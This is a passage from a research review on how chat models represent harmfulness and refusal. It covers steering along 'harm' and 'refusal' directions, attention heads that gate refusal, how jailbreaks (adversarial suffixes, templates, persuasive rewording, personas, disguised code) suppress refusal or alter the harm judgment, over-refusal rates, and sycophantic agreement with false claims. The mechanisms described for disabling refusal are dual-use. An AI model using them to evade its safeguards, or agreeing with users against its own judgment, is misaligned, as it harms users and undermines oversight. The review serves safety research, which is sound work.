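Both directions come largely from the same prompts, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, but the researchers read the states at a different token for each direction. The names suggest two different comparisons, one between harmful and harmless requests and another between refused and accepted ones. The "refusal direction" does not come from comparing refused and accepted requests that are equally harmful, which would be the natural way to isolate refusal.

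Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that held refusal constant by comparing refused harmful requests with refused harmless ones at the end-of-prompt token. The resulting direction was poor at producing refusals, as one would expect if that token mainly encodes refusal.

In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.1. For comparison, new requests have an average cosine with the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refuses them and −0.14 when it accepts them.

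The significance of a low cosine between harm and refusal directions is debatable. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that states at the template token varied along only 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models from different families, compared with more than 33 at tokens inside the request. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that near-perpendicular content and decision directions are "architecturally favored" rather than surprising. If so, a direction from the request and one from the template would probably have a low cosine even if there were no special separation between harm and refusal.

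The cosine between the two directions also varies with depth, which the average does not show. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) recomputed both directions on Llama 3.1, a close successor of Llama 3, using the same fixed set of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The cosine peaks at around layer 12 and drops in layers 20 to 28. They describe the directions as a single entangled subspace at layer 12 and as nearly perpendicular at layer 27. They report the late separation in five model families, so it is unlikely to be specific to Llama 2.

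### Steering at layers 9 and 11

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Zhao and colleagues added each one to the states of harmless requests, one layer at a time. Both produced refusals. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of the requests, and the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where it refused 100%.

The harmfulness direction was much weaker than the refusal direction on the other two models. Its best layer was again layer 9 on Llama 2, and about layer 13 on Qwen 2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models base refusal on the harm signal, but that this signal alone is sometimes not enough to cause a refusal.

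None of these layers is late. Layers 9 and 11 are about a third of the way up Llama 3's 32 layers. Arditi and colleagues also took their directions from the middle of the network, at layer 12 in Llama 3 and layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2. They had excluded the last fifth of the layers to avoid directions that merely suppress the opening words of a refusal, but the layers they chose are far below that cutoff. In Llama 3 and Qwen 2, the states at the end-of-prompt token already group by whether the model refuses in early layers.

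The separation here is mainly between positions in the prompt, whereas in GPT-J it was between layers. Steering can work well at a layer simply because enough layers follow it to process the change, so the steering results don't show at which layer the decision forms. Zhao and colleagues leave the role of individual layers to future work.

The depth pattern in Llama 3.1 also makes the steering results harder to interpret. If Llama 3 resembles Llama 3.1, layers 9 and 11 are close to the depth where the two directions are most alike. Steering along two similar directions should have the same effect, so the refusals at these layers are weak evidence of two separate mechanisms.

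### The reply inversion task

A better test needs a situation in which more harm and more refusal should lead to different words. Zhao and colleagues built one by changing the question the model has to answer.

1. They start with a harmless request, such as one about how to kill the lights in a room.
2. They put it after the words "User wants to", then ask whether the prompt could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
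3. Without any intervention, the model answers "No".
4. They add the harmfulness direction to the model's states and count how often the answer is still "No".
5. They repeat this with the refusal direction, with both directions reversed, and with harmful requests, for which the normal answer is "Certainly".

The table sets out what each account of a direction predicts, next to the results for Qwen 2.

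| Intervention | If the direction carries harm | If it carries refusal | Result on Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, add harmfulness direction | "Certainly" | "No" | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless request, add refusal direction | "Certainly" | "No" | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless request, subtract refusal direction | "No" | "Certainly" | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful request, subtract harmfulness direction | "No" | "Certainly" | Shifts to "No" |
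| Harmful request, subtract refusal direction | "No" | "Certainly" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The inversion task is the best evidence in the paper that the two directions do different things. The harmfulness direction makes a model refuse an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" in the inversion task. A direction that only raised the probability of certain words could not do both, but one that changes how harmful the model represents the request to be would. The clustering scores and the cosine show only that states differ between two tokens. The inversion task shows that later computation uses the earlier state in whichever way the question requires, which is part of what makes that state a judgment.

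The third row is the most useful for understanding the refusal direction. Subtracting that direction from a harmless request moved the answer towards "Certainly", as if the request had become *more* harmful. If the direction represented harmfulness, subtracting it should not have had this effect. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the intervention may just have been too weak.

The contrast is weaker because the two interventions differ in where they act as well as in what they add. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, but added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt, including the template. They used the whole prompt for the refusal direction because it had almost no effect when they added it to the instruction tokens alone.

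Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this in a follow-up experiment, where they extracted directions at several tokens and added each to the same range before the question. In both Qwen 2 and Llama 3, the direction from the end-of-instruction token was the most effective at turning "No" into "Certainly". The directions therefore still differ when the range is held constant, but the difference is closer to a strong effect versus a weak one than to two opposite effects. Adding the harmfulness direction to the whole prompt would complete the comparison.

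The researchers also had to adapt the wording to each model, because the smaller models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request. Two further wordings gave similar results, and so did a separate wording used for Llama 3. The researchers describe no inversion results for Llama 2.

### What the earlier state tracks

The inversion task shows that the model uses the earlier state when it judges harm. The task doesn't show how well that state corresponds to harm itself rather than to features that usually accompany harm.

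The model's internal representation of harmfulness differs by type of harm, which suggests that it is more than a general signal of danger and that a single "harmfulness direction" roughly summarises several judgments. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different risk categories in Qwen 2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for the other categories, while the corresponding refusal directions were much more alike, at 0.89. The differences also affected behaviour in the inversion task. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence made the model answer "No" for all requests in that category. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them, and subtracting the average direction over all categories did so for 52%.

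The same results would arise if the state mostly encoded topic. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that classifiers trained to detect harm from internal states often learn superficial cues. Their probes scored above 98% on requests from the collections used in training but failed on others. One probe for Llama 3.1 fell from 99.4% to 15.2% when tested on AdvBench. When the researchers replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes recognised only 8–37% of the new requests as benign.

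This criticism only partly applies. Wang and colleagues mainly read the final token in the last layer, not the end of the request, and a difference of two averages picks up stray cues less easily than a trained probe does. The inversion task also adds an intervention, but if a model judges harm partly by alarming words, a direction for alarming words would pass that task too.

Unlike the end-of-prompt token, which is the same for every request, the end-of-instruction token is whatever the user typed last. Among the sample prompts that Arditi and colleagues print, four of the five harmful requests end in a word, while three of the five harmless ones end in punctuation. A direction extracted at the end-of-instruction token could partly encode whether a request ends in a word or punctuation. Matching the last tokens of the two groups would remove this possibility.

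### Training a model to comply

If recognising harm is separate from deciding to refuse, training might change one without changing the other. Zhao and colleagues trained models on between 50 and 400 examples of answers that comply with harmful requests. The models then accepted harmful requests that were not in the training data, yet the harmfulness scores of those requests, which reflect the models' earlier internal state, barely changed.

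A second result from this experiment fits less well with a clean separation between recognised harm and refusal. The researchers measured the difference between the retrained model's states at the end-of-prompt token for harmful requests it now accepts and for harmless requests. The model refuses neither group, so a signal that encodes only the decision to refuse should cancel out. But adding this difference to the states of harmless requests still produced high refusal rates, and more training lowered them only slightly.

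Zhao and colleagues infer from this that the refusal representation also survives the training. In that case, the training must have changed something that normally turns this representation into a refusal, and the end-of-prompt state is not the final decision. Alternatively, the later token may also carry information about harm, which is consistent with the caveat in Arditi and colleagues. On either account, harm and refusal are not strictly divided between the two tokens.

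### How often the judgment survives a wrong answer

The most important question for an override is whether, in individual cases where a model accepts a harmful request, its earlier state still marks the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues provide figures on this in their evaluation of Latent Guard, a detector that labels a request harmful if its harmfulness score is positive and harmless if the score is negative.

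| Model | Accepted harmful requests labelled harmful | Refused harmless requests labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2 | 54.6% | 91.6% |

On Llama 2, the internal judgment is correct in nearly every case where the model wrongly answers a harmful request or wrongly refuses a harmless one. A detector that labelled everything harmful would do well in the first column but fail in the second, so a general bias towards one label doesn't explain the result.

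The result is much weaker for the other two models. The score is on the harmless side for about 41% of the harmful requests that Llama 3 accepted and 45% of those that Qwen 2 accepted. On this measure, those answers agree with the earlier state, so they are not overrides. The model appears to have missed the harm. The claim that models recognise harm and comply anyway is therefore well supported for one of the three models, and for little more than half of the cases in the other two. The inversion results come from Qwen 2 and Llama 3, so the best causal evidence and the best evidence of persistence come from different models.

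The low figures might understate what the models register. The accepted requests come from Sorry-Bench, and even Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe content, labelled only 37–59% of them as unsafe, so many may be hard or borderline cases. The detector's reference averages may also fit unfamiliar material poorly. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen 2 version initially detected 21.5% of sexual content. Adding a few examples from that category raised this to 94.1%, so the model's states contained the information even though the detector missed it with the original averages.

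However, the published figures already include some help of this kind. Zhao and colleagues added refused requests from Sorry-Bench and some accepted requests from the other collections to the detector's harmful reference group, because this made the detector more accurate. A useful comparison would be the share of *refused* Sorry-Bench requests that the detector labels harmful. If that share were also near 60% on Llama 3, the low figure would reflect the detector and have little to do with why the model complied.

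In Llama 3 and Qwen 2, the figures are higher for wrongful refusals, so over-refusal is the better-supported kind of override. But the wrongly refused requests come from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that contain alarming words, and the harmless reference group included other XSTest questions that the models had accepted. A refused question could score as harmless partly because it resembles those accepted questions. Without this advantage, Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly classified 40–80% of the harmless XSTest questions as harmful.

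### Rewording that changes the judgment itself

Models also accept harmful requests when they are jailbroken. Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds of jailbreak and found that the earlier state is preserved much better under some than others. Across the three models, the detector still labelled 91–100% of prompts as harmful when an adversarial string was appended to the request. When the request was placed inside a ready-made jailbreak template, the detector labelled all prompts as harmful on Llama 2 and Llama 3 but only 53.5% on Qwen 2.

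Persuasive rewording, which presents a harmful request as reasonable, gave different results. The detector labelled 41.6% of the successful prompts as harmful on Llama 2, 65.0% on Llama 3 and 75.0% on Qwen 2. Llama 2's internal judgment of harm persisted for almost every plain request it accepted, but the detector labelled most of the successful persuasive prompts as harmless. In those cases, the rewording seems to have changed the judgment itself, which led the model to comply. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish between jailbreaks that suppress refusal and those that change the judgment of harm.

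We can't easily tell how general these differences are from one version of each model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 150 small models. Models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same jailbreak prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models trained from scratch on the same data with different random seeds. The contrast between Llama 2 and Qwen 2 on a particular kind of jailbreak may therefore be partly due to chance in how each model was trained.

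Chua and colleagues found a similar split in Llama 3.1. Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harmfulness direction active and suppressed the refusal direction, which is the pattern of an override. Reworded requests suppressed the harmfulness direction and left the refusal direction active, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. The model complied with the reworded requests even though the refusal direction was active, which is hard to reconcile with any simple interpretation of that direction.

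The researchers also examined the model's internal states during the first 32 tokens of its answer. With persona prompts and reworded requests, a harm signal was strong while the model was writing the harmful text, even where the request had not registered as harmful. They extracted this signal by comparing harmful answers with benign ones, so it may reflect the text the model has just produced. For the reworded requests, this recognition came after the answer had begun, so the decision to start answering can't have overridden it.

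## Tracing how recognised harm is turned into refusal

Chat models sometimes recognise harm at the end of a request and comply anyway, so recognising harm and refusing are at least partly separate. The model may compute refusal from its harm judgment, in a step that sometimes fails. Or refusal may depend on separate cues, such as alarming words, and not on the judgment at all. To tell which is right, researchers have to find the components between the judgment and the refusal and check what they take as input.

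### A gate head and its amplifiers

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank searched for these components among the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B. He paired questions on sensitive topics in Chinese politics with harmless questions of the same form, and he proposes the following sequence:

1. A signal that the content is sensitive forms at layers 15 and 16.
2. A *routing gate*, head 17 in layer 17, starts the computation that leads towards refusal.
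3. *Amplifier heads* in later layers, especially 22 and 23, strengthen the push towards refusal.
4. Feed-forward blocks carry part of the signal alongside the heads.

The heads' attention patterns fit these roles. On a sensitive question, the gate attends mostly to the sensitive word, while on the matched harmless question it attends to punctuation. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, so they probably boost a signal already in the stream rather than search the question again.

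The gate is easy to miss because it barely affects the output directly. Frank measured how much each head's own output favours refusal words over the first word of an ordinary answer. By this measure the gate contributes less than 1% and ranks 292nd of the 1,152 heads. Halawi and colleagues also used a direct measure to check whether heads promote false labels, so their check would miss a head that acts mainly through later heads.

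### Necessity and sufficiency by interchange

Frank found the gate by activation interchange. He took the answer that follows the harmless question and measured how unlikely the model finds that answer after each question in the pair. Call this $L(s)$ for the sensitive question and $L(c)$ for the harmless control. The difference between them is the gap to explain. He then swapped one head's activation between the two runs:

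$$\text{necessity} = \frac{L(s) - L(s \leftarrow c)}{L(s) - L(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{L(c \leftarrow s) - L(c)}{L(s) - L(c)}.$$

Here $s \leftarrow c$ is the sensitive question with the head's activation replaced by the one from the control, and $c \leftarrow s$ is the reverse. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears without the head's response to the sensitive content. Sufficiency is the share that this response creates on its own.

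Over 120 pairs, the gate has a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. If the ordinary answer had an unlikelihood of 3 after the sensitive question and 1 after the control, the first swap would lower the 3 to about 2.98 and the second would raise the 1 to about 1.01. These effects are tiny but unlikely to be due to chance, because when Frank randomly flipped their signs 10,000 times, no flip produced a joint score as high as the gate's. He tested only ten heads this way, so the gate is the best candidate among those ten but may not be the best in the model.

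He then removed the gate and measured the later heads again. Five of six amplifiers contributed less to refusal, which shows that they partly depend on the gate. He repeated the analysis in two smaller models from Microsoft and Google.

| Model | Proposed gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
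| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The false-demonstration studies lack this kind of evidence that later heads depend on an earlier one in GPT-J. But this dependence is within the reporting stage, so it doesn't show that the gate takes the harm judgment as its input.

Frank screened nine more models with up to 72 billion parameters and found candidate heads with a necessity between 1.0% and 4.7%. He did not test whether later heads in these models depend on the candidates, so he does not claim that the models share a mechanism.

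### Removing the gate rarely changes the answer

A head can affect internal measurements without affecting the model's output. In a first test, Frank used an automated method to count how many of 30 harmful requests Phi-4-mini refused. The model refused all 30, both before and after he ablated the gate. After he ablated a group of heads in the gate's layer, it refused 28. Only an intervention on 26 heads in several layers had a large effect, reducing refusals to 18. After the corresponding intervention on groups of heads in Gemma-2-2B, that model still refused 29 of 30 requests.

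Human annotators then scored a larger set of Phi-4-mini's answers without knowing which intervention had produced them. They agreed on 194 of 198 answers, and a third annotator settled the rest.

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten leading heads across layers | 8 |
| 26 heads across layers | 14 |

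The ten leading heads matter more than the group of 26, so group size doesn't explain the effect. Refusal in Phi-4-mini depends on heads in several layers that can largely make up for the loss of one. None of the six conditions removed random heads from several layers, which would have been the natural control. The refusal counts also don't show whether the model still recognised the requests as harmful when it stopped refusing them.

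The link to behaviour is weaker still in Qwen3-8B, the model analysed in most detail. It refused only nine of Frank's 120 political prompts, eight of them about Tiananmen. On most of the others, the measured push towards refusal was evidently too weak to determine the answer, or the model handled the topic in some other way.

### Whether the gate uses the detected content

The gate sits one layer above the detection signal and attends to the sensitive word, but it could still be reacting only to the word itself and not to the signal. Changing the signal is a better test. When Frank subtracted increasing amounts of the political direction at the detection layer, Qwen3-8B's refusals on Tiananmen prompts fell steadily from 100% to 0%. This shows that refusal responds to the direction, although, as in other steering experiments, the intervention may have acted on refusal directly.

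Frank tested one way of disguising requests, which reduced the detection signal by 88% in Phi-4-mini and by 70% in Gemma-2-2B. The gate's effect under interchange, measured in this test along the detection direction, fell by about 99% in both models. In Phi-4-mini, the signal rose again in layers 24 to 29, too late to affect the gate in layer 13. Frank does not call this late signal an understanding of the request, since it might only reflect the unusual format.

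He then took the gate's activation from the plain version of each request and inserted it into the disguised one. In Phi-4-mini, this raised the number of refusals from 0 to 58 of 120, by an automated count. Removing this head changes almost nothing, yet inserting its activation restored refusal in about half the cases. Both results make sense if other heads normally provide the same signal and the disguise suppresses all of them. Nobody has checked the 58 refusals by hand. A similar test in Qwen3-8B restored no refusals, but by the same count that model refused only nine of the 120 plain versions, so there was little to restore.

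### A model that detects and doesn't refuse

If refusal is a separate step from detection, some models should detect a kind of content but have no policy of refusing it. Frank's companion study, *Detection Is Cheap*, gives Yi-1.5-9B as an example. The model encodes political sensitivity, but it never refused a political question in English and refused 6.2% of them in Chinese. Frank concludes that the model has a detection stage but that training never installed a stage that acts on what it detects.

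The case is suggestive but thin. Frank left Yi out of his main results because of problems with data quality. A low refusal rate also doesn't show that a model has no policy. In his results, two newer Qwen models refused none of the Chinese political questions, but their answers got the highest possible score for official framing. Yi wasn't among the nine models scored for framing, so it may have been steering its answers too.

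GLM-Z1-9B shows a similar separation within a single model. It answered all 32 political questions accurately in English but refused some of them in Chinese. Since the model had the information, its refusals reflect how it handles the topic in Chinese.

When a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse, its judgment alone wasn't enough to produce refusal. This could happen whether refusal normally uses the judgment or ignores it.

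### Inducing recognition and refusal separately

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to change harm recognition and refusal independently in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They report a *double dissociation*, meaning that either can change without the other. This is close to the independent-change condition for a judgment-then-report architecture.

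Researchers extracted one direction for recognising harm and another for carrying out a refusal. To test the recognition direction, they wrote 100 prompts that each had both an innocent and a sinister reading. Half asked for a story and half for practical information. They then added the recognition direction and counted how often the model's response reflected the sinister reading.

| Model | Sinister readings before | Sinister readings after | Share of the latter that were refusals |
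|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 4% | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral | 27% | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8% | 96% | 93.8% |

Only Llama 3.1 shows the dissociation, writing darker text with warnings but rarely refusing. In Mistral and Qwen 2.5, inducing recognition nearly always produced a refusal, as expected if they compute refusal from the judgment. However, the count includes refusals as cases where the model read the prompt as sinister, so a direction that made these two models refuse without changing how they understood the prompt would give the same figures. The reply inversion task of Zhao and colleagues avoids this problem because recognising harm and refusing call for different words in the answer.

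Llama 3.1's result doesn't count strongly against a link between judgment and refusal either. Writing a dark story usually breaks no rule, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In their examples from Llama 3.1, the story prompts produce dark stories, while the requests for information produce refusals. Refusal may depend on both the model's judgment of harm and its judgment of what the user wants it to do.

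Wu and colleagues tested the other half of the dissociation by adding the refusal direction to harmless requests. On one set of requests, refusals rose from 0% to 96% in Llama 3.1, to 42% in Mistral and to 18% in Qwen 2.5. Models can therefore refuse requests that aren't harmful, but it is unclear whether the steered models judged these requests to be harmful, because refusal rates don't measure how the models represented them.

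In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues switched off the heads they had identified as critical for refusal, then added the recognition direction at up to 20 times its normal strength. The text became more explicit, but the model never refused. In Mistral and Qwen 2.5, adding the direction produced refusals while those heads were working. If switching the heads off prevents those refusals too, recognition acts on refusal through the heads. Recognition and refusal would then be serial steps, although Wu and colleagues present the result as evidence that they are independent.

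### Conflicting maps of the same models

Researchers also disagree about how the directions for harm and refusal relate at different depths. Wu and colleagues find them strongly opposed in early layers, with a cosine near −0.9, and no more similar than random directions in deep layers. They describe an early reflex in which recognising harm suppresses the answer, followed by a separation that allows the model to recognise harm without refusing. Chua and colleagues find the directions most alike around layer 12 of Llama 3.1 and nearly perpendicular in late layers.

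Both groups studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict. They extracted the directions in very different ways.

| | Wu and colleagues | Chua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm direction | Probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts while refusal heads are off | Difference in mean states at the end-of-instruction token |
| Refusal direction | Probe on the change that the refusal heads make, for harmful against harmless prompts | Difference in mean states at the end-of-prompt token |
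| Prompts for extraction | 40 training samples | 300 harmful and 300 harmless |

The first method may create some of the opposition that it finds. Let $D_\text{on}$ be the difference between the states for harmful and harmless prompts when all heads work, and $D_\text{off}$ the same difference with the refusal heads off. In the derivation that Wu and colleagues give, the two directions are approximately

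$$v_\text{harm} \propto D_\text{off}, \qquad v_\text{refuse} \propto D_\text{on} - D_\text{off}.$$

The refusal direction therefore contains the harm direction with a minus sign. If switching off the heads doesn't change the harm signal, that signal cancels and only refusal remains. But if the signal is 9 with the heads on and 10 with them off, the subtraction leaves −1, which points opposite to the harm direction even though no component opposes harm. In early layers, where the model has computed little about refusal, such a remainder could dominate the result. Wu and colleagues got mostly code-like fragments when they decoded both directions at layers 5 and 15, so it isn't clear that the early directions represent harm and refusal.

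The method of Chua and colleagues probably errs the opposite way. They compute both directions by comparing the same harmful prompts with the same harmless ones. Any other difference between the two groups, such as topic or style, can enter the direction at the end of the request, and attention can copy it to the end of the prompt. The two directions would then look alike even if harm and refusal were unrelated.

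The choice and number of prompts can greatly change the cosine between two directions. In Yi-1.5-9B, Frank first measured a cosine of 0.83 between the political sensitivity and safety directions using eight pairs of safety prompts, then 0.06 using 120 pairs. He recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. GLM-4-9B gave a cosine of 0.93 at layer 6 with one set of political prompts and 0.16 with a broader set.

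The mid-depth peak is also less general than the late separation in Llama 3.1 might suggest. Chua and colleagues find no strong mid-depth peak in Qwen 2.5, where the cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network and rises at layer 28, the last. Across five model families, the most consistent pattern is a separation while the model is writing its answer. The degree of separation at the end of the prompt varies between families.

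The difference in extraction methods therefore probably explains most of the early disagreement. The two groups broadly agree on Llama 3.1's late layers, but low cosines are common in such high-dimensional spaces, and noisy estimates push them lower. Computing both pairs of directions from the same prompts, layers and tokens would show how much disagreement remains.

Even an undisputed map wouldn't settle whether refusal depends on harm. A head can read one direction and write another:

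$$\Delta h = c\,(v_\text{harm}^{\top} h)\,v_\text{refuse}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and the head adds refusal in proportion to the harm represented in $h$. The harm and refusal directions can be exactly perpendicular even when refusal depends entirely on the harm judgment.

### Training refusal to follow recognition

Chua and colleagues used their findings to design HARC, a training method that strengthens the connection between the two directions. On harmful prompts, it rewards the model for activating both directions together, at the end of the prompt and during the answer. On harmless prompts, it rewards the model for activating neither. It also trains the model on ordinary examples of refusal.

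HARC, which ties refusal more closely to recognised harm, made Llama 3.1's refusals more accurate. It reduced the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak from 43.0% to 9.2%, and the rate at which the model refused harmless XSTest questions from 10.9% to 3.5%. Training on the same examples without this coupling mainly made the model refuse more often. It reduced the jailbreak success rate to 15.7%, but raised the refusal rate on the harmless questions to 23.9%.

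HARC was least effective against requests that had activated neither direction before training, where the success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. This exception fits the account above, because these requests produced no harm signal for the training to connect to refusal. These results show what a model can learn, so they are only indirect evidence of how Llama 3.1 computed refusal before the training.

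### Harm is readable before the behaviour is settled

Li and Harris (2026) studied the same question in *SafeDepth* by switching whole layers on and off in models that skip some layers for some tokens to save computation. One such version of Llama 3 can skip any of layers 17 to 32, replacing each skipped layer with a small computation. It gave harmful responses to 41.67% of the requests in a test set, compared with 8.33% for the original model.

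A probe could already detect harm at layer 16, before any skipping, ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 95% of the time. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still registered as dangerous at layer 20 but ended in a harmful answer. By the reading test alone, these 62 cases count as overrides on individual prompts.

Li and Harris then tested the effect of skipping or running a single later layer. Skipping the layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one. Another 170 refusals stayed the same. This matches Frank's finding that removing a single component from Phi-4-mini seldom changed the answer. Still, the few reversals show that a readable harm signal at layer 16 doesn't guarantee a refusal.

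When the layers run also matters. Running all the skipped layers while the model processed the prompt cut harmful responses from 41.67% to 9.6%, while running them only as it generated the answer cut the rate to 36.4%. This supports the view that the decision to refuse largely forms before the first word of the answer. But restoring the layers only for the prompt also raised wrongful refusals of harmless questions from 12.0% to 27.6%, so some of the improvement came from refusing more often in general. Restoring them in both phases reduced harmful responses to 7.6% and wrongful refusals to 7.2%.

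Layers 18 and 20, a little above the middle of the model, helped most when restored on their own. Restoring either one during reading cut harmful responses from 50.0% to 21.9% in one comparison, while restoring layer 32, at the end of the model, had no effect. Qwen3-8B's gate is at a similar relative depth to layers 18 and 20, but the comparison is loose because skipping a layer may weaken the harm signal itself as well as the step from harm to refusal. An ordinary Llama 3 also never skips layers, so its errors may not resemble these.

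### Heads that refuse and heads that continue

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the closest counterpart to false induction heads. They studied Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 on pairs of similar harmful prompts, where the model refuses one version and tends to continue the other. Using path patching, they found a small number of heads that account for much of the difference. In Llama 2, the most important heads were in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27 of 32.

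The researchers set each attention head's output to zero and classified the head by the effect. They called it a *safety head* if harmful answers became more common, and a *continuation head* if harmful answers became less common, because such a head seemed to support the model's tendency to carry on the text. Multiplying the heads' outputs by five had the opposite effects. On AdvBench, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 16.0% of the time. Amplifying three safety heads lowered this rate to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads instead raised it to 64.2%.

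Deng and colleagues then used the reply inversion task to test whether the safety heads carry recognition of harm or refusal. The table shows how often each model identified harmful AdvBench requests as harmful.

| Safety heads | Llama 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 51.5% | 97.1% |
| Normal | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| Five times normal | 96.2% | 44.6% |

In Llama 2, the heads mostly support recognition, since the model misses far more harm without them. In Qwen 2.5, switching them off leaves recognition unchanged at 97.1%. Amplifying them to five times normal makes the model stop identifying harm, probably because they push it to refuse or answer "No" even when the right answer is "Certainly". That amplification is far outside the ordinary range, so the result from switching them off is more reliable evidence that these heads aren't needed for recognition.

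This difference makes it harder to divide a model neatly into early judgment and late reporting. Llama 2's safety heads mostly support recognition, yet one of the clearest is in layer 27, close to the output. A late head that protects against harmful answers may therefore not be part of a reporting stage. Deng and colleagues tested one kind of prompt in two models, so their division of roles may not apply to refusal in general.

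Continuation heads resemble false induction heads in that both push the model towards an output suggested by the prompt instead of the one it should give, and removing either kind makes that error less common. But false induction heads copy labels by definition, whereas Deng and colleagues classified continuation heads only by their effect on harmful answers. A continuation head might copy from the prompt, follow an instruction in it or just support fluent text. Calculating prefix-matching scores for these heads would show whether they copy, and removing them during a false-demonstration task would show whether they also promote wrong labels.

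Deng and colleagues describe safety heads and continuation heads as competitors, which is closer to two parallel routes than to a later stage reporting an earlier judgment. Harm recognition may feed the safety heads, while the continuation heads push against refusal without using that recognition. Every refusal could then depend on the harm judgment, but the model could still fail to refuse when the continuation heads outweigh the safety heads.

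## Testing whether the pattern carries over to sycophancy and lying

If language models generally form a judgment first and report it in a separate stage, the pattern seen with false labels and refusals should also appear in sycophancy and instructed lying. *Sycophancy* here means agreeing with a user's false claim, and *instructed lying* means giving a wrong answer because the prompt asks for one. Both resemble false demonstrations in that there is a correct answer and something in the prompt pulls the model away from it. They also resemble refusal in that most of the models are chat models, and training has shaped how they respond to people.

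### One set of heads for two tasks

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey compared two tasks in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" Pandey calls the other task "factual lying", although it only requires the model to say whether a statement is true or false.

For each task, Pandey ranked every attention head by how much its output at the last token changes between true and false claims. The comparison uses the top $\sqrt{N}$ heads from each ranking, where $N$ is the model's total number of heads, because two unrelated rankings would then share about one head by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 are the same in both tasks. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranges from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

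Some of that overlap would appear between any two tasks, but this general reuse explains only part of the result. Sentiment and topic tasks overlapped with sycophancy at 4 to 7 times the chance level, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks that involve correctness. The size of the overlap depends on the measure. When Pandey ranked heads by activation interchange, which tests their effect on the output, Gemma-2-2B still shared 10 of its top 15 heads. Llama-3.1-8B shared only 3 of 15, although the first method had found a 66% overlap.

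Path patching is better evidence because it tests the connections between heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the causal effects of 275 connections in the two tasks correlated at 0.993, so a connection that matters for one task matters about equally for the other. Correlations were similar in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The studies of false demonstrations and refusal don't compare their two cases in this much detail.

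The heads might still carry an answer instead of a judgment, since a false claim calls for a negative reply in both tasks. When Pandey decoded the shared direction into words, one end gave words such as "none" and "nothing", and the other gave words such as "yup" and "agreed".

The results from Qwen3-8B make that explanation less likely. The model agreed with the user's false claim on every held-out prompt, so its replies hardly distinguished true claims from false ones. Yet a probe trained on its states in the sycophancy task ranked a false statement above a true one 85% of the time in the other task. A signal that tracks falsehood therefore seems to remain in the model even though it agrees with the user. This is the study's best evidence that the signal persists, but it only shows that a probe can read the signal, not that Qwen3-8B uses it.

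### Removing the heads can increase or reduce agreement

When Pandey set the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model's agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Zeroing random heads with equally large output weights had a much smaller effect on the scores for agreeing and disagreeing.

The shared heads in Gemma-2-2B help the model avoid agreeing with a false claim, so they can't be the stage that overrides its judgment. They have the opposite effect to false induction heads, whose removal makes errors less common. They look more like the safety heads in Llama 2, whose removal makes harmful answers more common. The components that push Gemma-2-2B towards agreement must be elsewhere.

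The unchanged accuracy also fits poorly with Pandey's description of the heads. If they carried the signal that the model uses to evaluate claims in both tasks, removing them should make the model worse at evaluating isolated statements. The result is easier to explain if the heads pass on a judgment that other components form, or if the model has another way to evaluate isolated statements.

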